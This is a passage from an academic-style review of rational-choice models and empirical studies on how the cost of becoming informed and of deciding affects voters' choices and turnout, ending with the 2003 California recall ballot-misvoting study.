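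Downs and Martinelli assumed that voters learn less when others learn more. Heese shows that the opposite can happen. Take 401 voters, a fifth of whom vote left without learning anything. If the others are guessing, the left expects 60% of the vote whichever candidate is better, and the chance of a decisive vote is about 1 in 88,000. Now let the others be right 62.5% of the time. If the right candidate is in fact better, the left's expected share falls to exactly half, and the chance of a decisive vote in that case rises to 1 in 25. A voter who thought learning was pointless when everyone else was ignorant now has a good reason to find out whether the right candidate is better. (If the others learn even more, the right pulls ahead and her reason to learn shrinks again.)

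As a result, a large electorate can settle into either of two equilibria. In one, people learn enough for the better candidate to win almost every time. In the other, so many vote for the initial favourite without learning that the result is never close. The rest then have little reason to learn, and the favourite wins almost every time, even when the other candidate is better. Both equilibria exist under the cost conditions that made Martinelli optimistic, such as a cost of x³, and the bad one survives even if the cost of the first small gains in accuracy is far lower than that. It disappears only if voters start out exactly indifferent. One theorem in Martinelli's 2006 article seems to imply that every equilibrium in which people learn leads to the right result, but according to Heese's analysis, only one of these two does.

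Heese interprets the two equilibria as political cultures. Some people follow the news because they think a good citizen should, while others expect anything important to reach them through friends or social media. Heese uses this to explain why a 2019 meta-analysis found that campaigns to inform voters had little effect. A campaign makes information easier for one person to get but doesn't change what she expects of everyone else. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a leaflet reduces the information cost but not the decision cost. If turning facts into a choice is the hard part, leaflets would achieve little in any culture.

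### When thinking is harder for some people than for others

Sanders assumed that less educated people find political information harder to process. Friends can make up for this by supplying cues, but she thought people on low incomes were less likely to get political information from friends.

Triossi (2009), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, adds differences in skill to Martinelli's model, and they substantially weaken its conclusion. Voters are already exposed to information but need effort to process it, and less skilled voters need more effort to reach the same accuracy. Suppose the most skilled voter has the cost function x² from the example. For everyone else the cost is x² + αx, where α measures lack of skill and is spread evenly between zero and one. The first small gain in accuracy now takes almost no effort only for the most skilled voter.

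In an electorate of a million, only the 800 or so people whose α is below P find it worthwhile to learn anything. On average they are right 50.02% of the time, so together they add less than a fifth of a vote to the better candidate's expected total. The better candidate's chance of winning falls from 74% to 50.01%.

Triossi proves that this is the usual outcome. Unless the marginal cost of accuracy rises very slowly both as accuracy increases and as skill decreases, a large election is no more likely than a coin toss to choose the better candidate. If voters start out favouring one candidate, then under the same conditions there is no equilibrium in which anyone learns anything. One remedy in the model is to let only skilled people vote, but raising everyone's skills works just as well, and Triossi prefers that interpretation. Triossi's results would also rule out Heese's bad equilibrium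 when skills differ, but Heese reports that it still exists in a related model with uncertain costs, so the question remains open.

Differences in effort also matter when voters have conflicting interests. Heese (2020), in *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics*, considers a reform that benefits some people and harms others, when nobody knows in advance which group will benefit. Suppose 60% of voters have a little at stake, and the other 40% have a lot at stake and opposite interests. If only the 40% find it worthwhile to become informed, they all vote in their own interest, while the others guess and split evenly. The minority's side then wins 70% to 30%.

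In general, elections in this model turn out as if each vote were weighted in proportion to how well informed the voter is. When information is extremely easy to get, everybody is well informed and the majority wins. When it is moderately hard to get, each voter's information is proportional to what she has at stake, so a group's power is roughly its size times its average stake. If 600 people stand to gain £100 each from a policy and 400 stand to lose £300 each, the 400 defeat it, which also leaves the population better off overall.

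This view of rational ignorance is generous, since people with little at stake leave the decision to those with more. The view is less attractive if people are uninformed because they find thinking about politics difficult or have no time for it. They vote, but they have almost as little influence as if they had stayed at home. Heese also notes that outsiders can change the result by choosing whom to inform.

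### Choosing what to attend to

Martinelli's voter chooses how accurate to be, but not what kind of mistake to make. In models of rational inattention, an approach from macroeconomics, people choose both, and the cost depends on how closely their final choice tracks the facts. Hu and Li (2018), in *The Politics of Attention*, measure this by mutual information, the amount one could learn about the candidates' policies by seeing how a person votes. Someone who tosses a coin or always votes for the same party incurs no cost, because the vote doesn't reflect the policies.

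This measure partly supports Martinelli's optimism. With two equally likely possibilities and a hint that is right with probability ½ + x, mutual information is about 2x² when x is small. The first small gain in accuracy therefore takes almost no effort, and the effort then rises in the same way as in the 74% example. But this follows from the formula and is not evidence about how tiring people find it to think for a second.

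Flexible attention explains some behaviour that a simple accuracy model can't. Li and Hu (2022), in *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation*, ask what news a partisan with limited attention would choose. Suppose an officeholder from the other party is equally likely to have performed well or badly, and she would cross party lines only if she were more than 80% sure that the performance was good. A balanced source that is right 70% of the time is useless to her, because it can never make her more than 70% sure. For about the same amount of attention, she could follow a source that praises the officeholder only when the performance was definitely good, which might be after 22% of good performances. She then votes for her own party 89% of the time and switches when the source praises the officeholder.

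This is a sensible way to use limited attention, though it looks like prejudice from the outside. It makes partisans worse at rewarding good performance. But Li and Hu find that stronger partisanship can sometimes help, because when the two extremes cancel out, a centrist who follows balanced news decides the election.

Politicians also respond to voters' limited attention. In a model by the economists Filip Matějka and Guido Tabellini, as Heese describes it, attentive citizens react more to changes in policy, so candidates design their policies to please them. This makes policy worse for society as a whole, whereas in Heese's own model attention improves results. Hu and Li find that when attention takes more effort, voters notice only more extreme differences between what a candidate might do in office. In a later model by Hu, Li and Ilya Segal, a monopoly news provider selects the information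 to maximise people's attention rather than how well they choose.

Both of Hu and Li's models make the voter's problem much easier by assuming that voting is expressive. Each person supports whichever candidate looks better to her, and her reward for choosing well doesn't depend on whether her vote is decisive, so P drops out. This makes a large difference if she cares much about choosing well. Suppose that backing the better candidate instead of the worse one is worth £100 to a voter, whoever wins, and that accuracy costs what it did in the x² example. She would then spend a minute and a half on the decision, and a million voters like her would practically never elect the worse candidate. The assumed reward is the duty term in another form. It solves the free-rider problem by giving each voter a private reason to think, but only evidence can show how large the reward is for real voters.

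### Can the cost of accuracy stand for the cost of thinking?

Mathematically, C(x) can represent the effort of thinking as well as the effort of gathering facts. Triossi intends it as the effort of processing facts, and Hu and Li include the time spent on deliberation that helps people think. A voter who has read both manifestos and still can't tell which party would run the hospitals better can improve her accuracy by thinking, just as she could by reading. For decisions of that kind, C(x) covers both the information cost and the decision cost, although a voter who lacks facts then looks the same in the models as one who finds them hard to use.

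Martinelli's model fits less well when a voter is unsure of her own priorities. In the model, all moderates want the same candidate to win and only need to find out which. But a voter weighing a tax cut against a new hospital may know exactly what each party would do and still have to work out which she wants, and her neighbour may reach the opposite answer with equally good reason. If careful thought would lead 60% of people to one candidate and 40% to the other, most of the small advantages that added up in the example cancel out. With a cost of x² and a million voters, the candidate whom the majority would choose on reflection wins only about 56% of the time.

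Thinking also produces shared mistakes, because people who think alone can still fall for the same bad argument. Martinelli assumes that voters make independent errors, so these cancel out, and accepts that the analysis would change if people used the same sources or talked to each other. Like uncertainty about the number of partisans, shared errors make the result harder to predict, which makes P smaller in a close race. If any vote share from 45% to 55% is equally likely, P is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,550. Each voter then acquires almost no information, and the better candidate's chance of winning is about 50.005%. The 74% figure therefore depends on the same assumption that was a problem for the coin-toss model of P, that everyone knows almost exactly how the others are likely to vote.

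Even in the models where P matters, voters find it out for free. To choose the right x, the voter in Martinelli's example has to know how many people will vote, how many are partisans and how accurate the others have decided to be, and then solve the equation for P. In Heese's version she must also know which of the two equilibria the others are in. The thinking she then does about the candidates costs her a tenth of a penny. If working out how much to think took her just one second, that second would cost more than the thinking itself.

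She could skip the calculation and guess. Martinelli observes that if voters ignored the effect of a single opinion altogether, this small departure from rationality would have serious consequences, because nobody would learn anything. Overestimating the effect, however, helps. If everyone in the example believed that the chance of a decisive vote was 1 in 500, about three times its true value, each would spend a penny on judging the candidates, and the better one would win 98% of the time. Duffy and Tavits's players also overestimated their chance of being decisive, putting it at more than twice the actual frequency. So an electorate that overestimates P may choose better candidates than one that estimates it correctly.

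## How the cost of deciding affects turnout

Most models of how carefully people judge candidates assume that everybody votes. The calculus of voting lets people stay at home, and it implies that a hard choice is likely to keep some of them there, because it adds the effort of choosing to the cost of voting, C. When the British voter expected to spend three hours reading and hesitating, her C rose from £5 to £35, far more than the £6 her sense of duty was worth.

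But she can vote without making that effort, since voters don't have to read the manifestos. Voting at all costs her only the £5 trip, and the other £30 is the added cost of voting thoughtfully.

### Voting without deciding

At the published estimate of P, PB is worth less than a tenth of a penny, so she can ignore it. She then has three options.

| Option | Duty | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
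| Stay at home | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Vote for her usual party, or guess | £6 | £5 | £1 |
| Vote after three hours' thought | £6 | £35 | −£29 |

If a voter votes without thinking, and would still do so if deciding took thirty hours, the cost of deciding affects how well she chooses but not whether she votes. Adding all of it to C, the cost of voting in rational-choice models, therefore overstates how much it deters her.

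The cost of deciding can still keep someone at home if an informed vote would be worth the trip and a guess would not. In the village election with 200 voters, the right result was worth £500 to one woman and her PB was £2.50. Suppose she feels no duty to vote, the trip costs £1, her time is worth £10 an hour, and she doesn't know which candidate opposes the road past her house. A guess is as likely to hurt her as to help, so it is worth nothing. She should vote if she can find out in less than nine minutes, and stay at home otherwise.

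The effort also matters if only a considered vote satisfies a person's sense of duty. If the British voter's £6 depends on having thought about her choice, she has £1 left after the trip, which pays for six minutes of thought. The formula's single D doesn't distinguish a duty to vote from a duty to vote responsibly.

Party labels make it easy to vote without much thought. Reece and Thompson (2026), in *Partisan Elections and Partisan Voting*, studied court elections in North Carolina and Ohio that switched from nonpartisan to partisan, and found that the change had a large effect on how closely voting followed party lines. Without labels, people are less willing to guess. Meyer and Rentschler, in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, cite research on nonpartisan elections in which only a small share of voters were willing to express a preference, and many of those were guessing.

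### Being unsure lowers the benefit

The economist John Matsusaka offered one explanation in 1995 for why people who know little about an election vote less. According to the summary in *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention* (McMurray, 2010), a citizen who is unsure which candidate she prefers expects less benefit from voting, so a cost that a well-informed person would accept is enough to keep her at home.

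Tullock's accuracy term, A, expresses the same idea. Under it, a vote is worth half of PB to someone who is 75% sure of her choice and nothing to someone who is 50% sure.

In a large electorate, the expected benefit of voting is already close to zero, so halving it changes little. McMurray points out that in such an electorate, people whose sense of duty outweighs their costs all vote, nearly everyone else stays at home, and information matters only to a vanishing share of people in between.

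The argument works better if voters' confidence in their choice affects D. It would if, as Hu and Li assume, voters get satisfaction from backing the better candidate, whoever wins. An unsure voter would then expect little satisfaction from voting, and the effort of deciding could keep many people at home, even in a national election.

Matsusaka's explanation also doesn't fully account for why people already in the polling booth leave part of the ballot blank. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) cite the 1994 Illinois elections, when about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. At least 960,000 people voted for governor and left the amendment blank. Fatigue from working down the ballot doesn't explain this, because Illinois lists constitutional proposals first. The effort of reading the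 amendment could explain why these people had no firm opinion about it, but anyone with even a slight leaning could have voted that way with no extra effort.

### Leaving it to someone who knows

Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue that an unsure voter may do better to abstain, even when voting costs nothing. For example, suppose three voters all want the better candidate to win. One knows who that is, while the other two each think there is a 90% chance that it is the left candidate. A coin toss settles ties.

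| What the two unsure voters do | How often the better candidate wins |
|---|---|
| Both vote left | 90% |
| One votes left, one abstains | 95% |
| Both abstain | 100% |
| One votes right, one abstains | 55% |
| One votes left, one votes right | 100% |

If both uninformed voters follow their hunches, one time in ten they outvote the informed voter and elect the worse candidate. If both abstain, the informed voter decides the election.

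Suppose one of the unsure voters abstains and the other is considering a vote for the left. If the informed voter also votes left, the second unsure voter's vote changes nothing. It matters only if the informed voter votes right, which means the right candidate is better. So she can only do harm by voting left, even though she is 90% sure of her choice. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the item's value.

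The last row of the table works equally well because the two unsure votes cancel out. But the two voters would have to agree on which of them votes against her own hunch, whereas they can both abstain without agreeing on anything.

The reasoning requires a voter to imagine that her vote is decisive, which most of Esponda and Vespa's subjects failed to do. Feddersen and Pesendorfer reply that the advice to abstain is simple enough for anyone who can't choose between the candidates. Such a voter can leave the choice to people who know more without thinking about ties, and she also avoids the effort of deciding.

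The rule makes sense for a voter only if the people who know more want what she wants, which McMurray calls a strong assumption. The assumption is reasonable when the question is which candidate for coroner is competent. But the rule doesn't help a voter who has read both manifestos and can't decide between a tax cut and a new hospital, because she already has the facts and other voters' choices reflect their priorities, not hers. The swing voter's curse can therefore explain why people abstain when they lack information, but not when they have it and find it hard to weigh.

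### How much a voter needs to know

In the three-voter example, people know everything or nothing. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, gives each citizen a different probability q, from 50% to 100%, of being right about which candidate is better. Voting is free. In equilibrium, people vote if their q is above a threshold T and abstain if it is below.

Suppose that the votes other people cast are right 85% of the time. The better candidate is then more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind, so an extra vote for the worse candidate has a better chance of changing the result than an extra vote for the better one. In a large electorate, the ratio between these chances is the square root of the ratio of right votes to wrong votes, which here is the square root of 85/15, or about 2.4. A voter should therefore vote only if she is at least 2.4 times as likely to be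 right as wrong, which puts the threshold T at about 71%.

If q is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the people above 71% are right about 85% of the time on average, so this is an equilibrium. Turnout is 59%. Someone who would be right two times out of three stays at home, even though voting would take her no effort. The average q is 75%, so people between 71% and 75% vote despite knowing less than average.

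McMurray's other two examples have more people with low q than with high q. Turnout is 52% if the best-informed citizens are always right, and 56% if they are right only 51% of the time. Turnout doesn't fall when everybody is nearly guessing, because a person's decision to vote depends on how much they know compared with everybody else. The poorly informed example is closer to real elections, because it produces an expected margin of 1%, compared with 52% in the other.

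Helping one person decide how to vote makes her more likely to vote, but it also gives everyone else more reason to leave the choice to her. A measure that helped everyone equally could therefore raise or lower turnout.

In *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, McMurray (2025) looks for this effect in surveys from 19 US presidential elections between 1948 and 2020. Interviewers rated how well informed each respondent seemed on a five-point scale. One extra point made a person about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. If her own rating stayed the same but 10% of the voters in her state moved from the low to the high end of the scale, she became about three percentage points *less* likely to vote. The same pattern appeared among people who had already voted for president and were deciding whether to vote for Congress. Education and age gave similar results, but income did not.

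This pattern is hard to explain without some form of deference, because in the ordinary calculus other people's knowledge gives someone a reason to stay at home only through P. But the pattern is a correlation, and McMurray's adjustments remove only lasting differences between states and nationwide changes. They don't remove the effects of, for example, a hard-fought local campaign that both informs people and changes who turns out.

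### When every vote moves the result a little

The swing voter's curse depends on ties, which are very rare in a large electorate. *The Marginal Voter's Curse* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2014) describes a similar effect that doesn't depend on ties. A larger margin of victory may give a party a stronger mandate, and under proportional representation it brings more seats. In either case, every vote moves policy slightly towards one party.

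Suppose the better party has three votes and the worse party has one, so the better party's share is 75%. One more vote for the better party raises its share to 80%, a gain of five points, while one more for the worse party lowers it to 60%, a loss of fifteen. A vote changes the shares less when it goes to the party that already has more votes, and the better party usually leads. A voter who tossed a coin would therefore lower the better party's share by five points on average. To avoid lowering it on average, she has to choose the better party at least 75% of the time.

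That is a stricter standard than the swing voter's curse sets. In a large electorate where three quarters of the votes are right, she would need to be right only 63% of the time under McMurray's square-root rule. Herrera and colleagues find that more people abstain when margins matter than when only winning does, and that in large elections a vote's effect on margins outweighs its effect on who wins. In their laboratory test of the idea, *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray 2016), poorly informed players abstained under both winner-take-all and proportional representation, and more did so under proportional representation.

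In this version, a voter has to imagine only a slightly larger or smaller majority, which is easier to picture than an exact tie. It still depends on her trusting the other voters, and it still takes her information as given.

### Buying information when one can stay at home

A voter who can abstain and leave the choice to better-informed people has less reason to become informed herself. Meyer and Rentschler model an election in which each voter can pay to find out which candidate is closer to her own views, and then decides whether to vote. They ask whether compulsory voting would lead more people to pay for this information.

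Compulsory voting has two opposite effects on whether people become informed. When voting is voluntary, an uninformed person has no reason to vote, so someone deciding whether to become informed weighs the effort of going to the polls as well as the effort of learning. When voting is compulsory, she has to go anyway and weighs only the effort of learning, which encourages her to learn. But compulsion also brings uninformed people to the polls, and their random votes make an informed vote less likely to change the result, which discourages learning. The first effect is stronger when learning takes little effort compared with voting, and the second is stronger when it takes a lot.

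They tested this on 360 students at Utah State University, who voted in groups of five. In each round, a student received a position between 1 and 100 and earned more the closer the winning policy was to it. One option would lead to a policy between 1 and 50, the other to a policy between 51 and 100, but students couldn't tell which was which unless they paid for information. Voting cost 2 points, and the information cost 3, 9 or 15.

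When voting is compulsory and uninformed voters choose at random, the other four voters split evenly 37.5% of the time. For a student at one end of the scale, the right option is worth 50 points more than the wrong one. She would guess right half the time, so information is worth 50 × ½ × 0.375, or 9.4 points, to her. She should buy it at 3 or 9 points but not at 15. When voting is voluntary and information is priced at 15 points, few people buy it and few vote, so her vote makes or breaks a tie about 72% of the time. Information is then worth about 18 points to her, just above the 17 she would pay to get it and vote.

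The predicted shares in the table follow from Meyer and Rentschler's equations. The last column gives the share of uninformed students who voted even though they didn't have to.

| Price of information | Predicted to pay, compulsory | Predicted to pay, voluntary | Who paid more often | Uninformed who voted anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 72% | Compulsory voters | 15.1% |
| 9 | 20% | 42% | No significant difference | 17.6% |
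| 15 | 0% | about 19% | Voluntary voters | 20.0% |

As the theory predicts, compulsory voting increased learning when information was cheap and reduced it when information was expensive, but the effect reversed at a higher price than predicted. Meyer and Rentschler attribute this to the uninformed students who voted anyway. Their votes made informed votes less likely to decide the outcome, which removed much of the advantage of voluntary voting.

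The students' behavior also confirms that people don't treat deciding as a condition of voting. A strong sense of duty in a few of them probably doesn't explain this, because 43% of the students who ever faced the choice voted uninformed at least once. But the mistake cost them only about three cents per vote, at 70 points to the dollar.

Meyer and Rentschler started with only the two lower prices. When the results didn't match the theory, they fitted a quantal response model, which allows for people's errors. It predicted that voluntary voters would become the better informed group at a price of 15, and twelve more sessions confirmed this. That is better evidence for the model than a good fit to data already collected. They also let the error rate differ between the two decisions, reasoning that seeing which option to vote for is easy but working out what the information is worth is much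 harder. This allows for the difficulty of thinking, though the experiment doesn't measure it separately.

Rohde (2024) finds something similar in a model of fines for not voting. A small fine always leads more people to become informed, but a fine large enough to make everybody vote has this effect only if voting itself is costly. *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2016) reports a field experiment showing that how much people learn depends on their costs and incentives to vote. A poorly informed non-voter may therefore be uninformed because she doesn't plan to vote, rather than not voting because she is uninformed.

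### Partisans and the undecided

Larcinese (2009), in *Information Acquisition, Ideology and Turnout*, asks which people have most reason to inform themselves. In the model, voters know what the governing party is like but have to spend time finding out about the challenger. Information is unlikely to change the decision of someone who expects little difference between them and would probably stay at home anyway, or of a committed partisan who would vote anyway. It is worth most to a person who is close to indifferent between voting and staying at home, for the same reason that thinking is worth most to someone whose expected gain and loss from voting are equal.

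Larcinese predicts that information raises turnout among people with weak party loyalties and lowers it among people with strong ones. A person who expected no difference between the parties may discover one and decide to vote, while a partisan may discover that the parties are more alike than she thought and stay at home.

The data come from about 3,200 people in the 1997 British Election Study. Respondents named as many of their local candidates as they could and answered seven true-or-false questions about politics. Larcinese combined the results into a knowledge score, which averaged 4.3. Knowledge varied with party attachment as predicted. After controlling for education, age and many other factors, people at the second of five levels of attachment scored 0.1 points higher than people who felt no attachment to a party, those at the fourth scored 0.6 points higher, and those at the fifth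 scored 0.4 points higher.

The turnout results support only part of the prediction. Among people with no party attachment, one extra point of knowledge went with a rise of about five percentage points in the chance of voting, while among the most attached there was almost no change. Information matters less to partisans, as predicted, but it doesn't appear to reduce their turnout. Planning to vote may also lead people to learn more, so Larcinese repeats the analysis using only differences in knowledge that come from outside influences, such as the local supply of news. The estimated effects are then larger, at about 17 percentage points for the unattached and 7 or 8 for the most attached.

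Sanders also used education as a stand-in for the effort of thinking. British graduates scored about 1.4 points higher on political knowledge than people with the least schooling, but among people with the same score, graduates were barely more likely to vote. If education made choosing easier in some way that knowledge doesn't capture, and easier choices raised turnout, that gap should have been larger. The test is rough because a person who finds politics easy to think about will probably also remember more of it.

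### Knowing more or thinking less

Testing whether easier decisions raise turnout requires a case in which something other than voters' own interest in politics made the decision easier. A referendum in Copenhagen came close. The city had let four of its fifteen districts run more of their own affairs for a trial period, and then asked voters in all fifteen whether to extend the arrangement to the whole city. In 2005, the economist David Dreyer Lassen compared residents of the trial districts with those elsewhere in the city. The trial had taught residents more about what decentralisation would mean, through no effort of their own, and Lassen concluded that being informed made people substantially more likely to vote. Herrera and colleagues list two later studies that also find a causal effect.

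This is good evidence that poor information keeps some people at home, but it doesn't show whether they stay home because they lack facts or because they find the choice hard. Someone who has lived under a local council for several years knows how it works and whether she likes it, so she no longer has to read about the proposal or imagine how she would feel about it. She may also have more at stake, because a "no" result would take away something she already has.

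Online voting guides come closer to reducing the effort of thinking, because they do much of the weighing for the voter. A user answers questions about policy, and the guide ranks the parties by how well their positions match her answers. People who use these guides vote more often than people who don't, but they may have been more interested in the election to begin with. To avoid this problem, Simon Munzert and colleagues encouraged a random selection of people to use a guide before the 2017 German federal election. They found no clear effect on turnout.

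That fits the point that deciding is optional. If most people who find the choice hard vote anyway, by habit or by party label, then a guide changes how they vote or how confident they feel, but there are few non-voters left for it to bring to the polls. It could equally mean that people who stay home because the choice is hard are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. A guide also provides facts about the parties, so even a large effect on turnout wouldn't show whether people voted because they knew more or because deciding took less thought.

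An experiment could separate the effect of having information from the effect of an easier decision by giving one group a plain list of the parties' positions, and a second group the same list plus a ranking of the parties based on each person's priorities. Both groups would have the same facts, but only the first would have to weigh the positions themselves. If the second group voted more, the difference would be due to the ranking. But the ranking might raise turnout partly by making people more confident or by nudging them to vote, so the experimenters would also need to ask both groups how hard it was to choose.

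## How large the mental cost of voting is

Some researchers study the effort of choosing a candidate by asking people in surveys how hard they find it. Others study what voters do in the polling booth when a confusing ballot or a long list of names makes the choice harder. Neither group appears to have measured the assessment cost, which is the effort of working out whether voting is worthwhile.

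### Asking people how hard it is

The political scientist André Blais included questions about the costs of voting in surveys at the time of the 1995 Quebec referendum and the 1996 British Columbia election. Blais and colleagues report that 87% of respondents thought voting took half an hour or less, and about 80% found it very or somewhat easy to get information to decide how to vote. Both costs looked small, though the cost of getting information looked slightly larger. But people who get the information easily can still find the choice difficult.

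In a later survey, Blais and colleagues asked about deciding how to vote. During the last week of the October 2008 Canadian federal election, about 4,000 people in British Columbia and Quebec rated how easy they found it to go to the polling station, to make up their minds about the parties, and to make up their minds about the party leaders. The researchers averaged the last two answers, which were very similar, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). They put the same questions to the same people at the next provincial elections, and slightly more than half replied.

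| | Going to the polls | Making up one's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, federal election | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Average difficulty, provincial elections | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Share giving the easiest possible score, federal | 60% | 27% |
| Certain to vote, easiest to hardest score, federal | 69% to 48% | 68% to 63% |
| Said they had voted, easiest to hardest score, federal | 87% to 67% | 86% to 80% |
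| Certain to vote, easiest to hardest score, provincial | 69% to 42% | 70% to 54% |

Most people find getting to the polls trivial. Deciding how to vote is harder, and about a third gave it a score of 0.5 or more. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.25, so many people who struggle to decide have no trouble getting to the polls.

People who found it hardest to get to the polls were 21 percentage points less likely to be certain to vote in the federal election than those who found it easiest. The difference was 5 points between those who found it hardest to decide how to vote and those who found it easiest. Both figures control for age, education, political interest, sense of duty and how much the person cares who wins, among other things.

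Comparing the two ends of the scale exaggerates the importance of the trip, because hardly anyone finds it very difficult. If the effect is proportional to the score, making the trip very easy for everyone would raise the share of people certain to vote in the federal election by about three percentage points, and making the choice very easy would raise it by a little under two. In the provincial elections, the increases would be about four points for the trip and four and a half for the choice. Blais and colleagues compare typical differences between people and find that the trip matters more in both types of election, though only narrowly in the provincial ones.

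It isn't clear why difficulty in deciding had a larger effect on reported turnout in the provincial elections. People found the choice slightly easier in those elections, so harder choices can't be the reason. The effect on reported federal turnout was also significantly larger in British Columbia than in Quebec.

The effect is modest by either method. In the federal election, a typical difference in sense of duty was associated with a shift in voting intention about six times as large as the shift associated with a typical difference in the difficulty of deciding. This fits the earlier argument that people who find the choice hard can still vote by habit or party label.

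### Who finds voting difficult

Blais and colleagues had only one general question, on how easy or difficult people found it to vote, for 23 elections in Canada, France, Germany, Spain and Switzerland between 2011 and 2015. About 83% answered "very easy" or "somewhat easy", and 2.5% answered "very difficult". The average difficulty score was 0.25, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 in nearly every election. Other things equal, 92% of those who found voting very easy said they had voted, compared with 81% of those who found it very difficult.

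This confirms that felt cost and turnout are related outside Canada too, but the question can't separate the effort of getting to the polls from the effort of deciding how to vote. Its wording mentions that some people find voting "difficult or inconvenient", which probably makes respondents think of the trip. Only four elections had an average above 0.3, and three of them were Swiss. A Swiss voter can cast as many votes as there are seats and divide them among candidates from different parties. This complicated ballot may well explain the high scores, though three elections in one country are limited evidence.

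In *How costly is voting?*, Santana and Aguilar Fernández (2021) used data from the same project to find out who considers voting costly in national elections. Voting seemed easier to people who identified with a party, were interested in politics, had more education, belonged to a union or had lived in the region for longer. It seemed harder to women and to people in rural areas. Having children at home made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. The single score evidently reflects both the mental cost of deciding and the cost of getting to the polls, since people who identify with a party have less to decide and rural voters often have further to travel.

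Sevi and Blais (2022), in *Does Voting in One Election Reduce the Expected Cost of Voting*, separated the difficulty of deciding from the difficulty of voting, using a survey of about 42,000 Canadians before the 2019 federal election. The average difficulty was 0.31 for deciding whom to vote for, 0.12 for getting to the polling station and 0.11 for casting the vote once there. The averages were similar in 2008. Other things equal, people with more education found getting to the polling station and voting slightly easier but deciding slightly harder, which shows why it matters to separate these costs.

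Sanders used education as a proxy for how easily people process political information. But education seems to make it harder to reach a decision, which fits better with Wolfinger's suspicion that educated people see too much complexity in most policies to decide. Education may still make information easier to understand. It may also make choosing easier by raising interest in politics, an effect the comparison leaves out because it holds interest constant.

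### Finding it easy and not doing it

In the same survey, people who identified with a party scored 0.18 lower than others on the difficulty of deciding, a large gap when the average is 0.31. They scored only 0.01 lower on the difficulty of the trip to vote. They may know the parties well enough to choose quickly and sensibly, or they may never consider voting for anyone else, and a score of zero is consistent with either explanation.

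High scores are just as ambiguous. Imagine that the British voter spends three hours on the manifestos and finds the choice painful, while her neighbour tries for a minute, finds it equally painful and gives up. Both would give a score of 0.8, but at £10 an hour her time is worth £30 and her neighbour's 17 pence. The surveys measure how hard the choice felt, but C, the cost in the calculus of voting, depends on how much effort a person expects to make, which can't be worked out from an average on a scale from 0 to 1. Sevi and Blais asked people how many minutes they expected to spend getting to the polls and casting a vote, but they asked only about the difficulty of deciding, not the time it would take.

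The link between difficulty and turnout is also a correlation, and the errors could go in either direction. Riker and Ordeshook thought that people play down the costs of voting when they consider voting important. Santana and Aguilar Fernández tested for this rationalisation and found evidence of it. If someone who doesn't care about voting calls it a nuisance and abstains, her indifference explains both.

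Rationalisation may distort what people report about the trip more than what they report about the choice. In Sevi and Blais's data, people with a strong sense of duty reported that the trip and casting the vote were easier, but not that the decision was. So rationalisation might help explain why the trip appears to matter more for turnout. Blais and colleagues adjust for duty, which should remove some of the distortion, but a survey question measures a person's sense of duty only roughly.

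Other biases could hide an effect of difficult choices on turnout. People who have already decided not to vote may never try to choose a candidate, and so may report no difficulty, while those who intend to vote discover how hard the choice is. Blais and colleagues also control for how much people care about the result and by how much they prefer their favourite party. If a hard choice keeps people at home by making them care less who wins, these controls remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

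### Expecting voting to take longer than it does

People can also misjudge the costs of voting beforehand, and Sevi and Blais were able to check this for time. Among Canadians who voted in 2019, those who had not voted in 2015 expected to spend 23 minutes getting to the polling station and 16 minutes voting, but afterwards reported 10 and 8. They overestimated the total by 21 minutes, while those who had voted in 2015 overestimated it by 9.

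Overestimating the time by this much could keep someone at home. If the British voter's time is worth £10 an hour, the 39 minutes people expect voting to take would cost her £6.50, which is more than the £6 her sense of duty is worth to her. The 18 minutes it really takes would cost her £3. The true effect may be larger than the survey suggests, because only people who voted could report how long it took, so the comparison leaves out anyone put off by the time they expected it to take.

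Sevi and Blais think that voting teaches people how easy it is. Their best evidence comes from interviewing the same people at two elections. Canadians who had voted in the 2008 federal election lowered their difficulty ratings for the next provincial election by about 0.03 more than those who hadn't, both for deciding and for getting to the polls. In Bavaria, people who had voted in a state election rated the federal election a week later about 0.05 lower than they otherwise would have. These changes are small, and voters differ from non-voters in ways that a survey can't fully capture.

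This learning corrects a known mistake about the trip to the polls, but nobody knows whether people also misjudge how hard it is to choose. Someone who finds deciding easier the second time may have learned that it takes less thought than she feared, or she may simply be able to choose the same party again.

### Marking the wrong name

If the layout of the ballot changes how a person votes once she is in the polling booth, the time and trouble of getting there can't be the reason, because she has already made the trip.

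On 7 October 2003, Californians voted on whether to remove their governor, Gray Davis, and on who should replace him. Anyone with 65 signatures and $3,500 could stand, and 135 people did. Officials drew a random alphabet and used it to order the names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, they moved the name at the top of the list to the bottom. Each county then arranged the names into pages and columns in its own way, so it was nearly random whether an obscure candidate's name appeared next to a famous one on a particular ballot.

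*Who Misvotes?* (Shue and Luttmer, 2006) measures how often voters choose a candidate by accident. It compares the vote shares of 132 minor candidates across 13,772 precincts when their names were directly above, below or beside one of the three leading candidates on the ballot and when they were not. Being next to a leading candidate added 0.037 percentage points to a minor candidate's share, which averaged 0.05%. About one in a thousand of a leading candidate's supporters voted for each neighbouring candidate by mistake, and such mistakes made up at least 0.25% of all votes.

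Shue and Luttmer found two reasons to think that most people who voted for a name next to the famous one did so by mistake, rather than because they noticed it while looking for the famous name and liked it better.

- In some counties, voters looked up a candidate's number in a booklet and punched it out of a separate card that showed only numbers. Candidates whose numbers were neighbours on the card also gained votes, although this result was only weakly significant.
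- When names stood side by side, a neighbour gained five times as many votes if the space for marking that neighbour's name was the one closest to the famous name.

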